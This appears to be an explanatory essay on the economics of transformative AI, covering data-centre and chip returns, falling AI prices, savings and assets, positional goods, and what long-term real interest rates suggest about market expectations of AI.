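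A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. To earn its owner 15 percent a year over ten years, with no value left at the end, it would have to bring in about $8.5 billion a year. If it lasted only five years, it would have to bring in about $12 billion a year. A return of 15 percent is realistic for now. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps arrange rentals, reports that contracts of four or five years usually lock in returns "in the teens". Most of the tenants are AI developers, and the owners can borrow against the contracts.

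Those returns depend on compute staying scarce. An owner who has already paid for a data centre is better off renting it out at any price above the running cost than switching it off, so in a glut, rents could fall by roughly nine-tenths before owners started shutting down. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that investment by the five large owners would reach $770 billion this year and pass $1 trillion in 2027. On the trend at that time, it would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up reserves to sustain it.

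### How long a chip keeps earning

AI chips seem to last a long time physically. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites records from an American supercomputing centre that replaced 0.36 percent of its A100 chips a year, and 0.82 percent of its newer H100s. Both are Nvidia GPUs, the type of chip that most AI runs on. According to the blogger Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, though Nvidia introduced that chip in 2020. But Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* quotes an unnamed Google architect who says heavily used chips last three years at most. The operators' records are better evidence than one anonymous estimate, although the H100 figure covers only 146 days.

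A chip can stop being worth running while it still works. Google closed its last P100 chips to customers in September 2026, nine years after their launch, for reasons other than hardware failure. Nvidia's recent GB300 delivers about 37 times as much processing per dollar as the P100, according to Epoch AI. If a data centre's power supply is fixed, an old chip also uses electricity that a new one could use to earn several times as much. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that the old chip's resale value can then approach zero.

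Accountants have to choose a server's lifespan in advance. By 2023 the three largest cloud companies all used six years, according to theCUBE Research. Amazon has since cut its figure to five because AI technology is changing so quickly, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in June 2026. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) shows how this choice affects profits, using the example of a $40,000 chip. Spreading the price over eight years instead of four lowers the reported annual cost from $10,000 to $5,000, which makes profits look better although the business itself is no different. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate such costs by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees and says software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

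Rajgopal points out that an old chip that still works does not prove that the investment was profitable. In an invented example, a $40,000 chip earns $24,000 in its first year and costs $2,000 a year to run, and its rental price halves every year.

| Year | Rent | Left after running costs | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24,000 | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| 2 | $12,000 | $10,000 | $32,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,000 | $36,000 |
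| 4 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $37,000 |
| 5 | $1,500 | Switched off | $37,000 |

The owner never gets the $40,000 back, even before counting interest. If the chip spends its first year in a warehouse waiting for a power connection, it will earn only $15,000 in total after running costs. But if the chip starts work on time and the rent falls by a third each year instead of by half, it runs for seven years, brings in about $54,000 after running costs, and earns its owner about 15 percent a year.

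Processing per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so if chip rents followed the cost of processing on new chips, they would fall by about a third a year. For some work, old chips may be falling behind faster than that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw processing grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that new chips are better suited to agents than their speed alone would indicate.

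Rents for AI chips have recently gone up. SemiAnalysis found that a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, although most people in the market had expected newer chips to push the price down. Some customers were renewing at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. This suggests that chips may not always lose value quickly, but the evidence covers only six months of a severe shortage. New computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the shortage will end if demand grows more slowly than that.

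### When AI gets cheaper and demand grows

The price of AI output is falling much faster than the price of the chips that produce it. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had put the fall at five- to tenfold a year and attributed it to competition, better hardware and better algorithms.

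Better algorithms also run on old chips, so if they let a chip do 13 times as much work and the price per unit of work falls to a thirteenth, the chip's owner loses nothing. Better hardware helps only the people who buy it.

Suppose an old chip earns its owner $2 an hour by answering 1,000 questions at 0.2 cents each. A year later, the price per question has fallen 13-fold, but better algorithms let the chip answer only eight times as many, so it earns $1.23 an hour. If customers now ask 30 times as many questions, their total spending has more than doubled, but the chip's owner earns 38 percent less. Today's chips could therefore be a bad investment even if demand for AI soars.

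### Developers, chip makers, energy and land

AI developers sell something that costs almost nothing to copy. They can charge for a model only while it is better than cheaper alternatives, and the rivals that *The Epoch Brief* tracked had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. A developer's real asset is its ability to make the next model, which depends on its staff, its customers and its access to compute. If AI takes over the research, the leading company might pull further ahead, or anyone with enough compute might be able to catch up.

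Developers' growth also depends on compute they don't control. OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the world's supply of compute by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026 that they can't do that forever. Further growth would then require building data centres faster.

Chip makers' sales depend mostly on growth in compute, so they could fall even if every existing chip stayed in use. If the world has 100 chips, adds 60 a year and replaces 10, manufacturers sell 70 a year. If the total stops growing, they sell 10. Nvidia's high margins also attract competitors. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Factories for the most advanced chips take years to build, which protects existing manufacturers for a while.

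Power stations and grid connections also take longer to build than chips, so someone who already has a large connection can charge people who would otherwise wait for one. That advantage lasts only until supply catches up. If robots can build data centres cheaply, they can presumably also manufacture solar panels, batteries and turbines cheaply.

Nobody can manufacture more land, which is why Trammell and Patel expect resource owners to receive all income in the very long run. Particular plots can still lose value. Offices in a city centre are expensive because people commute to them, and their owners could lose heavily if the work moved to data centres in the desert, even if people still paid for a prestigious address. Mineral deposits are scarce too, but high prices encourage new mines, recycling and substitutes. Owners can't move land or mines abroad, so governments can easily tax or seize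 them.

### Ordinary shares, bonds, cash and skills

Most savers who own shares own a mixture of companies, many of which sell to households. The commenter on L Rudolf L's essay gave Walmart and Apple as examples of businesses that do well when ordinary people have money to spend. If wages collapsed, such companies might spend less on staff but lose customers. A broad fund could therefore do worse than AI companies in that future, which is the one savers most need to insure against.

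An index fund could keep its value even if most of its companies failed. If 30 percent of its money were in companies whose value rose tenfold, and the rest became worthless, the fund would still triple. The fund also adds new companies as they grow, though at whatever price they have reached by then. It could still lose out if the big winners stayed private, or if AI developers competed away the profits of listed companies before listing their own shares.

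Bonds pay what the borrower promised and no more, however fast the economy grows. An inflation-linked government bond that pays 100 in today's purchasing power in 30 years costs about 55 if the real interest rate is 2 percent. If the rate rose to 5 percent, the bond's price would drop to about 23. Someone who kept it to the end would still receive the full 100 unless the government defaulted, which could help if they had lost their wages.

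Cash is the easiest asset to spend in an emergency, but governments can easily create more of it. If AI makes goods much cheaper to produce, a given sum might buy more. But central banks generally aim for slowly rising prices and could issue enough money to maintain them. If they did, people holding cash would gain nothing from the cheaper production.

For most workers, the largest asset is their own future pay. A 30-year-old who expects to earn $50,000 a year until 65 has $1.75 million in future wages, before discounting, but cannot sell them in advance or spread them over several occupations. The same commenter expects companies to automate the rarest and most expensive skills first, because that saves them the most money. This would hurt lawyers but help people who could never afford one. Skills probably keep their value longest where the law requires a human or customers want one. Owning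 something that profits from automation would offset part of the risk to wages, as in the hedging model described earlier, but only for people who can buy it.

### Who can buy a stake in AI

American law largely reserves shares in private companies for people who are already well off, and few others can get them except by working for the company. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let everyone else buy shares in one of the leading AI developers. The company set aside up to 20 percent of the offered shares for ordinary investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). By the end of the first day, investors who received shares at the $83 offer price were up 17 percent, while those who bought at the opening price of $111.50 were down 13 percent.

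OpenAI filed for an IPO in June but is still private. It valued itself at $852 billion in March 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO*, 2026). In a September interview, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work that safety would require (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in its June listing, offers another way to invest in AI because it owns the world's largest AI data centre as well as its rockets.

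Many savers already own a little of these companies without having chosen to. Amazon holds nearly 15 percent of Anthropic and Google about 14 percent, so anyone with a broad American share fund had an indirect stake before the listing. Revell (2026) notes in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that index funds and workplace pensions should also come to hold Anthropic directly. Their holdings may be small at first, because many indices count only shares that are free to trade, and the offering covered about 5 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion.

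### Giving everyone a share of compute

People without savings can't use any of these routes. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman suggested "universal basic compute" as an alternative to a basic income. Everyone would receive part of a future AI model's computing power, and could use it, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research. This resembles the universal basic capital that Trammell and Ho discuss, except that people would receive computing power instead of shares.

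Each person's share of compute would be small for now. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once. An equal split among eight billion people would give each person between 6 and 31 minutes of one agent's work a day. Shares would go much further with efficient open models, because the same chips could run billions of them. If nearly everyone received compute but only companies had a profitable use for it, most people would sell theirs, and the scheme would amount to a basic income that rose and fell with the rental price of compute.

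Unlike cash, a share of compute would become more useful as AI improved. But recipients would hold an entry in an account, and the companies that run the data centres could refuse to honour it unless a government made them. A fixed percentage of the world's compute would grow as companies built more, but a claim on particular chips could be almost worthless within five years, like the chip in the example. A scheme based on such claims would have to keep buying new chips.

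## What money could still buy when most goods are cheap

Owning the right assets through the transition is useful only if there is still something to spend the income on. Musk assumes that machines can supply whatever people want when he predicts that they will run out of things to do for people. The economist Fred Hirsch gave the best-known reason to doubt this in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. Some goods, such as access to a particular beach, stay scarce however productive factories become. Hirsch called these positional goods because people's access to them depends on their position in the distribution of wealth. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, illustrates the argument by saying that every American household might own a car, but they can't all have a holiday home in the Hamptons or a child at Harvard. Lee accepts that some goods are limited but finds Hirsch's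 conclusions needlessly gloomy.

Writers now use "positional good" in two main senses. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality, at least for some years. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, uses the term for goods that people judge mainly by comparison with what others have. Access to the sea is positional only in Hirsch's sense, since a swimmer can enjoy it without comparing it to anything. Housing in general is positional only in Frank's sense, since builders can put up more houses, but a house feels small if the neighbours' are bigger. A place in the richest 1 percent is positional in both senses.

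Three kinds of goods could stay scarce after the transition: things in fixed supply, such as a stretch of shoreline or an original painting; rank, including status and influence; and the attention of particular people. Technology can make some scarce goods abundant. In 1958 the economist Roy Harrod counted mansions with large staffs among the pleasures that most people could never have. Robots that cook, clean and garden could make much of that life common, but they couldn't add homes in the most desirable part of New York, another of Harrod's examples.

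The case for wealth keeping its use then goes like this:

1. People want some things that nobody can multiply.
2. Owners sell or rent these things to the highest bidders.
3. How much people can bid depends on how their wealth compares with that of other bidders.
4. So relative wealth stays useful even when everything else is cheap.

### When everyone else becomes a hundred times richer

Suppose a town has 1,000 households and 50 shore houses, and every household would spend up to half its wealth on one. The 50 richest households get the houses, at a price just above the most the 51st would pay. If the 51st has $2 million, a shore house costs about $1 million. A dentist with $4 million, all in cash, can easily afford one and plans to buy at retirement.

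Suppose everyone else's wealth rises a hundredfold before the dentist retires. Shore houses then cost about $100 million, and the dentist can bid only $2 million. The dentist can still buy as many cars as before if factory goods cost the same, or ten times as many if their prices fall to a tenth, but can't buy the house in either case.

A neighbour who had $4 million in shares now has $400 million, but the house on the shore still costs a quarter of this neighbour's wealth, so it is no more affordable than before the hundredfold growth. People whose wealth grows only as fast as everyone else's stay in the same position relative to others. A family whose shares grew from $200,000 to $20 million still can't afford the house.

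Famous beaches are a poor reason for most people to save. Most savers are more likely to compete for a home on a quieter street or near their grandchildren. The same arithmetic applies to those homes, and it favours saving early. Before the change, a household with $1.9 million needed another $100,000 to match the 51st household. Afterwards it needs another $10 million, which it can't earn if wages have collapsed.

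Very rich people may also want different things from everyone else. Trammell and Patel suggest that quadrillionaires might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but would ignore the million or so family homes around Kansas City. Ordinary houses could therefore get cheaper while the best locations became extremely expensive.

### What stays scarce if machines can make everything

The economists Imas and Trammell, who debated the future of great fortunes, also disagree about what people will spend their money on. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift towards a "relational sector" of jobs that customers want a human to do, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. Machines could do most of the work in these jobs. A doctor might hand over everything to them except explaining the diagnosis and supporting the patient, and patients might pay extra to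 have a human do that part.

Imas's precedent is farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now. People can eat only so much, so as they grew richer they spent more of their income on other things. Today the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

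Imas also has experimental evidence that people want things more when others can't have them. In his work with Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for an identical product after learning that a random group would be unable to buy it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. In his work with Graelin Mandel, exclusivity raised bids for a human-made art print by 44 percent and for an AI-made one by 21 percent. The AI-made print gained less apparently because buyers assumed that AI could always produce another. These results show that people will pay more for exclusivity, but not that they would give up years of spending to get it.

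Trammell expects new inventions to absorb most of the extra spending. In the June 2026 interview with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian of the distant past who might have expected much richer descendants to get all the horses, yogurt and yurts they could use and spend the rest on singers. People instead found many new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell added that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. Society still spends almost nothing on these performers, although it has become hundreds of times richer since then.

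This is a good reason not to predict everyone's future spending from what billionaires buy today. But performers are a small part of the relational sector, which Imas says already employs nearly 50 million Americans. Neither economist expects people to run out of things to want. Their disagreement matters to savers mainly because it affects prices. New machine-made goods tend to get cheaper, so modest savings would buy a lot of them. But a sought-after teacher's time goes to whoever pays most, so its price rises as other people get richer.

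Human attention in general could still become cheap. If wages collapsed, millions of people would be looking for paid work, and anyone with a little capital could hire a tutor or a gardener. Only people who were hard to replace would remain expensive to hire.

The return on savings depends on what the saver wants to buy. Trammell gave the example of a robot that turns into 100 robots within a year, while the number of ballerinas stays the same. Measured in robots, that is a return of about 10,000 percent. But suppose a ballet performance costs one robot this year and 90 robots next year. Someone who skips a performance now and buys a robot instead will have 100 robots next year, enough for only about 1.1 performances, which is a return of 11 percent. People who save to buy positional goods should expect much lower returns than the growth of the economy suggests.

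### People who have enough and people who never do

How much an extra dollar would be worth after the transition depends on what a person wants. Suppose a person's spending, the value of their investments and everyone else's wealth all rise a hundredfold. The table compares a dollar saved for that future with a dollar spent today, before adjusting for the probability of that future.

| What the person wants | Benefit of one more dollar then (today = 1) | Value of a dollar saved today |
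|---|---|---|
| A comfortable life and nothing more | 0 | 0 |
| More of everything, with risk aversion of 2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| More of everything, with logarithmic utility | 0.01 | 1 |
| A larger share of something fixed | 0.01 | 1 |
| As much as possible of something that more resources can always produce | 1 | 100 |

Someone who wants only a comfortable life has little reason to save for a future where most goods are cheap. Owning a whole planet would hardly make their life better than owning half of one. Most people's wants for food, shelter and entertainment probably have a similar limit, which is why the claim that abundance makes savings useless sounds plausible.

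For some people, twice the resources would be twice as good. Trammell's example is a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness and counts each new happy life as adding to it. A classical utilitarian could use the energy of whole stars to run simulations of happy beings, and the last star would do as much good as the first. Other people might want to explore the universe or expand their own minds. More energy could also stay useful to people who want to live as long as possible, if twice as much kept them alive twice as long.

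Most people want several kinds of things, and after the transition only their unsatisfied wants would give them a reason to spend more. Suppose that 99 percent of the benefit someone gets from another dollar today comes from comforts, and 1 percent comes from helping to create happy lives. Suppose also that a dollar saved now grows to $100 by the time more comforts add nothing. If each of those dollars still does as much for happy lives as it does today, saving the dollar is worth as much as spending it now. Even a minor want can therefore justify some saving, as long as it is never fully satisfied and the price of meeting it doesn't rise.

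It is hard to know how many people have such an interest, and Imas doubts that many want to accumulate wealth for its own sake. Someone who has never given much money to a cause may also be rationalizing if they cite an unlimited concern for it as a reason to keep their shares.

### Claims on other galaxies

The universe contains enough resources for these preferences to matter. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that people could reach and settle about 4 billion galaxies. If governments divided them in proportion to today's wealth, taken here as $500 trillion, someone with $1,000 would get 0.8 percent of a galaxy, or about 800 million stars, assuming 100 billion per galaxy.

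Someone who values each star equally could prefer this use of $1,000 to any holiday, since even a one-in-a-million chance of such a division would be worth 800 stars on average. But this reasoning lets an extremely unlikely event outweigh everything a person would otherwise enjoy, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities well. Anyone who uses it to justify saving should also compare it with other unlikely outcomes, such as a gift today improving how people eventually use those galaxies.

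The calculation also assumes that wealth decides who gets what. If governments divided the galaxies equally among eight billion people, each person would get half a galaxy, however much they had saved. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists the allocation of resources in space among the decisions that could become locked in after AGI, so whichever rule governments chose might last.

Space is also finite, so one person's larger share leaves less for others. If everyone wants more of it, its price will rise with the bidders' wealth. People would take a very long time to use up everything within reach, but claims to it could become expensive as soon as trading began.

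### When bidding doesn't decide

Societies already distribute many scarce things without selling them to the highest bidder. They can open a beach to the public, let residents vote on who may use it, or hold a lottery for the houses beside it. If governments distributed most positional goods in these ways, the second step of the argument would fail, and extra wealth would be much less useful.

Free access can also cause problems, because too many visitors can spoil a beach. According to Tyssedal, Hirsch described how a positional good can become crowded, more expensive, or harder to qualify for when too many people want it. Good jobs often go to the people with the best qualifications, so applicants spend more and more years in education. Savings help these applicants only if they can buy a better education or more time to study.

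Donald Hirsch, in *Note Biografiche*, discusses spreading positional goods around, a compromise that his father's work suggested. Every Londoner could receive vouchers for an equal amount of scarce road space. As with shares handed out to citizens, poorer residents would probably sell theirs to richer ones if the law allowed it. Savings would also still be useful in a lottery for the 50 shore houses if winners could sell. If they couldn't, the dentist with $4 million would have the same chance of getting a house as a neighbour with $400 million.

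As with redistribution in general, voters might be more willing to ration such goods after full automation, but wealthy owners might use their political influence to prevent rationing. A saver has to allow for both possibilities, and the outcome could differ from one good to another.

### Copies, substitutes and new kinds of rank

People could also lose interest in goods whose supply is fixed, because AI might provide many good substitutes. Fast transport could bring distant coasts within reach, and a simulated beach might eventually feel like a real one. A swimmer who only wants warm water and quiet would then have no reason to bid for scarce beachfront property.

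Substitutes work less well when people want the original because it is the original. Donald Hirsch recalls that when MIT put its teaching materials online for free, it emphasised that using them was not the same as an MIT education. AI could give everyone a better tutor than any professor, but families might still compete for a place at MIT for the classmates and reputation.

People can create new sources of status. Only one person can be the richest in the world, but others can be respected as chess players, gardeners or parents, and they can start new clubs with new champions. Savings buy little respect in a club that admires skill. It is much harder to create more influence over a whole country or planet, so people who want that kind of influence have a better reason to keep accumulating capital.

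### Whether higher rank makes people happier

Frank uses two thought experiments to show that people care more about rank for some goods than for others. In the first, people choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet, and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most say they would take the smaller house. In the second, they choose between four weeks of holiday where others get six, and two weeks where others get one. Most take the four weeks. If AI gave everyone more free time, people might therefore enjoy it without minding that others had even more.

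Studies of happiness also suggest that relative income matters. According to Frank, richer people in a country tend to be happier than poorer ones at any given time, but average happiness often stays about the same as the country grows richer. People also tend to be less happy when their neighbours earn more, and the studies suggest that where people choose to live doesn't fully explain this. Economists still dispute how much growth raises average happiness, and none of these studies covers growth as fast as the transition might bring.

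If people want rank, everyone saving more can't make the group better off. If every household in the town doubled its wealth to compete for a shore house, the same 50 would get the houses and the price would double. The town therefore has a reason to discourage the competition, but a household that stopped saving while the others continued would still lose its place.

The happiness research suggests that savers could aim to keep up with the people around them rather than with trillionaires. Frank argues that people mostly compare themselves with those nearby and care much less about people distant in space or time. Someone whose friends and neighbours all live on the same public income might be content with it, even if strangers owned galaxies. But an income that would look luxurious today could feel like poverty to someone whose friends all held AI shares.

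## What long-term interest rates say about market beliefs

Interest rates show indirectly how much people in general want to save. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer more. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this to work out whether investors as a group expect transformative AI:

1. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, because extra money will do them little good.
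2. People who expect to be dead also have less reason to save.
3. Transformative AI would bring either very rapid growth or extinction.
4. So if investors expected it within 30 years, they would demand a much higher real interest rate on 30-year loans.
5. Long-term real rates were low.
6. So either investors thought that transformative AI was unlikely in that time, or they were making an enormous mistake.

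The first two steps apply the reasoning that makes one person's saving look pointless to everyone at once. Andrews and Farboodi explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) that expecting extinction and expecting abundance affect bond prices in the same way, because investors who expect either will pay less today for a later payment. That makes interest rates easier to interpret than share prices, which extinction would lower and abundance might raise. But it also means that we can't tell from a high rate whether investors are hopeful or afraid.

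### How the rate depends on what people expect

The saver in the earlier example kept saving until the last dollar saved was worth as much, averaged over all futures, as a dollar spent today. A safe bond pays the same amount in every future that has people in it. If those futures become richer or less likely, the bond has to promise more before anyone will hold it. For a whole economy, this gives a formula:

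real interest rate = impatience + extinction hazard + θ × growth − ½ × θ² × variance of growth

All the terms are yearly. Impatience is how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait. The extinction hazard is the chance that everyone dies in a given year. θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. It equals the coefficient of risk aversion used earlier, so θ is 1 under logarithmic utility.

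The last term is there because people save more when they are unsure how rich they will be. If θ is 2 and growth typically differs from its average by 2 percentage points, this extra saving lowers the rate by only 0.08 points. If growth typically differs from its average by 10 points, it lowers the rate by 2 points.

In an example from Chow and colleagues, θ is 1, impatience is 1 percent and there is no uncertainty. Growth of 2 percent then produces a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent produces one of 31 percent. Real rates in their data never went above 5 percent. But few investors could be certain of 30 percent growth, so it is more useful to know how a chance of transformative AI would affect real rates.

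### What a chance of transformative AI adds

With the same preferences and 2 percent growth, people will pay about $41 for a bond that pays $100, in today's purchasing power, after 30 years. That is a yield of 3 percent. If there is a probability p that transformative AI arrives well before the bond matures and leaves its holders either dead or too rich to care about the payment, the payment matters only with probability 1 − p. The bond's price therefore falls to (1 − p) × $41, and its yield rises by −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30, where ln is the natural logarithm. At a probability of 25 percent, the price falls to about $30.50 and the yield rises by 0.96 points, to 3.96 percent.

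| Chance that transformative AI arrives well before the bond matures | Added to a 30-year yield (points) | Added to a 10-year yield (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 75% | 4.6 | 13.9 |

The 30-year figures are almost the same if people become very rich rather than infinitely rich. If growth jumps to 30 percent halfway through the bond's life, people end up 38 times as rich as they would otherwise have been, and a 25 percent chance of this adds 0.93 percentage points to the interest rate instead of 0.96. The 10-year figures are less accurate for sudden wealth than for extinction, because people have less time to get rich. A 50 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent after five years adds 4.3 points instead of 6.9.

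At modest probabilities, these effects are small compared with how much rates move anyway. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the American 10-year real yield rose 0.29 percentage points in ten days, from 2.63 percent on 6 November to 2.92 percent on 16 November. That is nearly as much as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI would add to the yield on a 30-year bond.

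Suppose that the 30-year yield would be about 2 percent if nobody expected transformative AI, with a standard deviation of 1 point from other influences. A yield of 3 percent, roughly the level in August 2026, then best fits a market belief that transformative AI has a 25 percent chance of happening. But it fits that belief only 1.6 times better than a belief that there is no chance, and 2.4 times better than a belief that the chance is 50 percent. The yield is strong evidence only against extreme beliefs, such as a 75 percent chance, which fits over 400 times worse than no chance.

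Ten-year yields are a better test of short forecasts. Under the same assumptions, a 10-year yield of 2.95 percent fits investors who expect nothing unusual almost 200 times better than investors who see a 50 percent chance of growth jumping to 30 percent after five years. Bond traders as a group clearly don't expect explosive economic growth by the early 2030s, but they could still see a one in four chance of transformative AI by the 2050s.

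Halperin is similarly cautious in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a March interview. He uses interest rates as a rough check on forecasts of growth above 10 percent, but accepts that they would make an expectation of 5 percent growth hard to detect, even though that would be faster than growth in the late 1990s boom.

### Whether rates follow expectations in practice

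Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested the link between growth and interest rates in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Using surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, they compared expected growth over the next ten years with 10-year real rates. They took those rates from inflation-linked bonds where they could, and elsewhere subtracted expected inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. They also adjusted for the risk that a government would default.

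When forecasters raised their expectations for growth by 1 percentage point, real rates tended to rise by between 0.2 and 1 point. The average was 0.53, compared with the full point that logarithmic utility predicts. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. Andrews and Farboodi report that the 2026 version of the paper also finds a positive link between real rates and both expected growth and the growth that followed. Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link, but they used shorter-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation.

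The weaker response makes little difference to the 30-year bond's yield. With a θ of 0.5, a 25 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent after 15 years still adds 0.78 percentage points. A more serious limit is that no country in the data expected growth near 30 percent, so applying the estimates to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

The evidence on death comes mostly from individuals. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another experiment there, people invested more in crops and livestock after learning they would probably live longer than they had thought. In the United States, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills by about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

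Extinction should reduce saving even more than these cases suggest, because a dying parent can still save for children who will survive. But a medical diagnosis is much more convincing than a forecast about AI. The closest parallel is the Cold War, when the danger was shared. Chow and colleagues cite a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, in which people tended to save less where they thought nuclear war was more likely. With so few countries, this is only suggestive.

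### When riches would not raise rates

Growth raises interest rates only if people who become richer care less about an extra dollar. They might care just as much if, like the households bidding for shore houses, they judged their spending entirely by comparison with other people's. If everyone's wealth rose together, nobody would feel richer, so they would have no new reason to stop saving.

New products could have the same effect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the incentive to save depends on what economic growth provides. People who expect ten times as much food and furniture have little reason to save for it, while those who expect an expensive treatment that adds 40 years of healthy life have an excellent reason. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions, but point out that the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.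 They also accept that people who never think ahead won't change their saving, though professional traders who do could still move rates.

The gains might also go to only a few people. If everyone else expected to get no richer, they would keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors have far more influence on asset prices than poor ones, and that an economy could hardly grow by 30 percent a year without most people benefiting. The second claim is doubtful, because wages could easily collapse while output soared.

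Suppose the bond buyers in the example see a 25 percent chance of riches or extinction, and also a 10 percent chance of a wage collapse that cuts their spending to a fifth of what it would have been. A dollar would be worth five times as much to them after the collapse, so they will pay more for a safe bond. The yield falls to about 2.5 percent, half a point lower than if they expected nothing unusual. In a formal model summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* finds that a race to own more capital before the transition could instead push rates up.

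The argument that low interest rates show investors don't expect transformative AI depends on investors mostly imagining that it would make them rich or kill them. This is the argument's biggest weakness, because many people who worry about AI also imagine that it would make them poor.

### How far real rates have risen

Real interest rates were very low when the debate began. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4 percent, so buyers were certain to lose purchasing power if they held it to maturity. The American 30-year real yield was still below zero in March 2022. It averaged 0.7 percent in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent.

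The 30-year real Treasury yield rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.58 percent by December 2025 (St. Louis Fed, 2026, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*). Halperin put it at 2.75 percent on 31 March 2026 and called that the highest in 20 or 25 years, though within historical norms. It was around 3 percent in mid-August, near an 18-year high (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Reuters), and touched 3.02 percent on 20 August (Kotok, 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). The 10-year real yield, also 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, was 2.95 percent in early December 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

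This rise may have causes other than investors starting to take transformative AI seriously. If AI explained the whole increase in the 30-year yield from December 2025 to 20 August 2026, the formula would imply that investors had gone from seeing no chance of transformative AI to seeing a 12 percent chance. Under the same assumption, the figure is 35 percent when measured from the end of 2022 and 50 percent when measured from the 2022 average. The result therefore depends heavily on which starting point one considers normal.

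### Other reasons for the rise

Many other things did change. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the increase in 10-year yields between February and September was in the real yield, so higher expected inflation is not the main reason. The other possible causes are borrowing by AI companies, government deficits, the Federal Reserve and ordinary growth.

Robertson reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. AI is driving this borrowing, but nobody has to expect transformative AI for it to happen. A company may borrow to build a data centre because it expects good profits for five years. Silicon Continent's *r without g* describes long-term rates as a race between demand for assets and their supply. Between 1950 and 2024, American demand grew by 415 percent of GDP and supply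 by only 31 percent, which pushed rates down. AI companies are now adding to supply by selling bonds and shares, so rates could rise even if nobody expected explosive growth.

Governments are borrowing even more. The American deficit is about $1.9 trillion this year, or 6 percent of GDP. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) argues that government borrowing is the real cause of the rise in long-term rates. In early November, after the midterm elections, AI shares fell because investors feared tighter rules on data centres. Brooks reasons that if AI borrowing had been driving up long-term rates, they should have fallen too. But the rate for lending from ten to twenty years ahead did not fall. He adds that companies are borrowing far less, relative to what they save, than they did in the technology boom around 2000, while government borrowing is large by historical standards.

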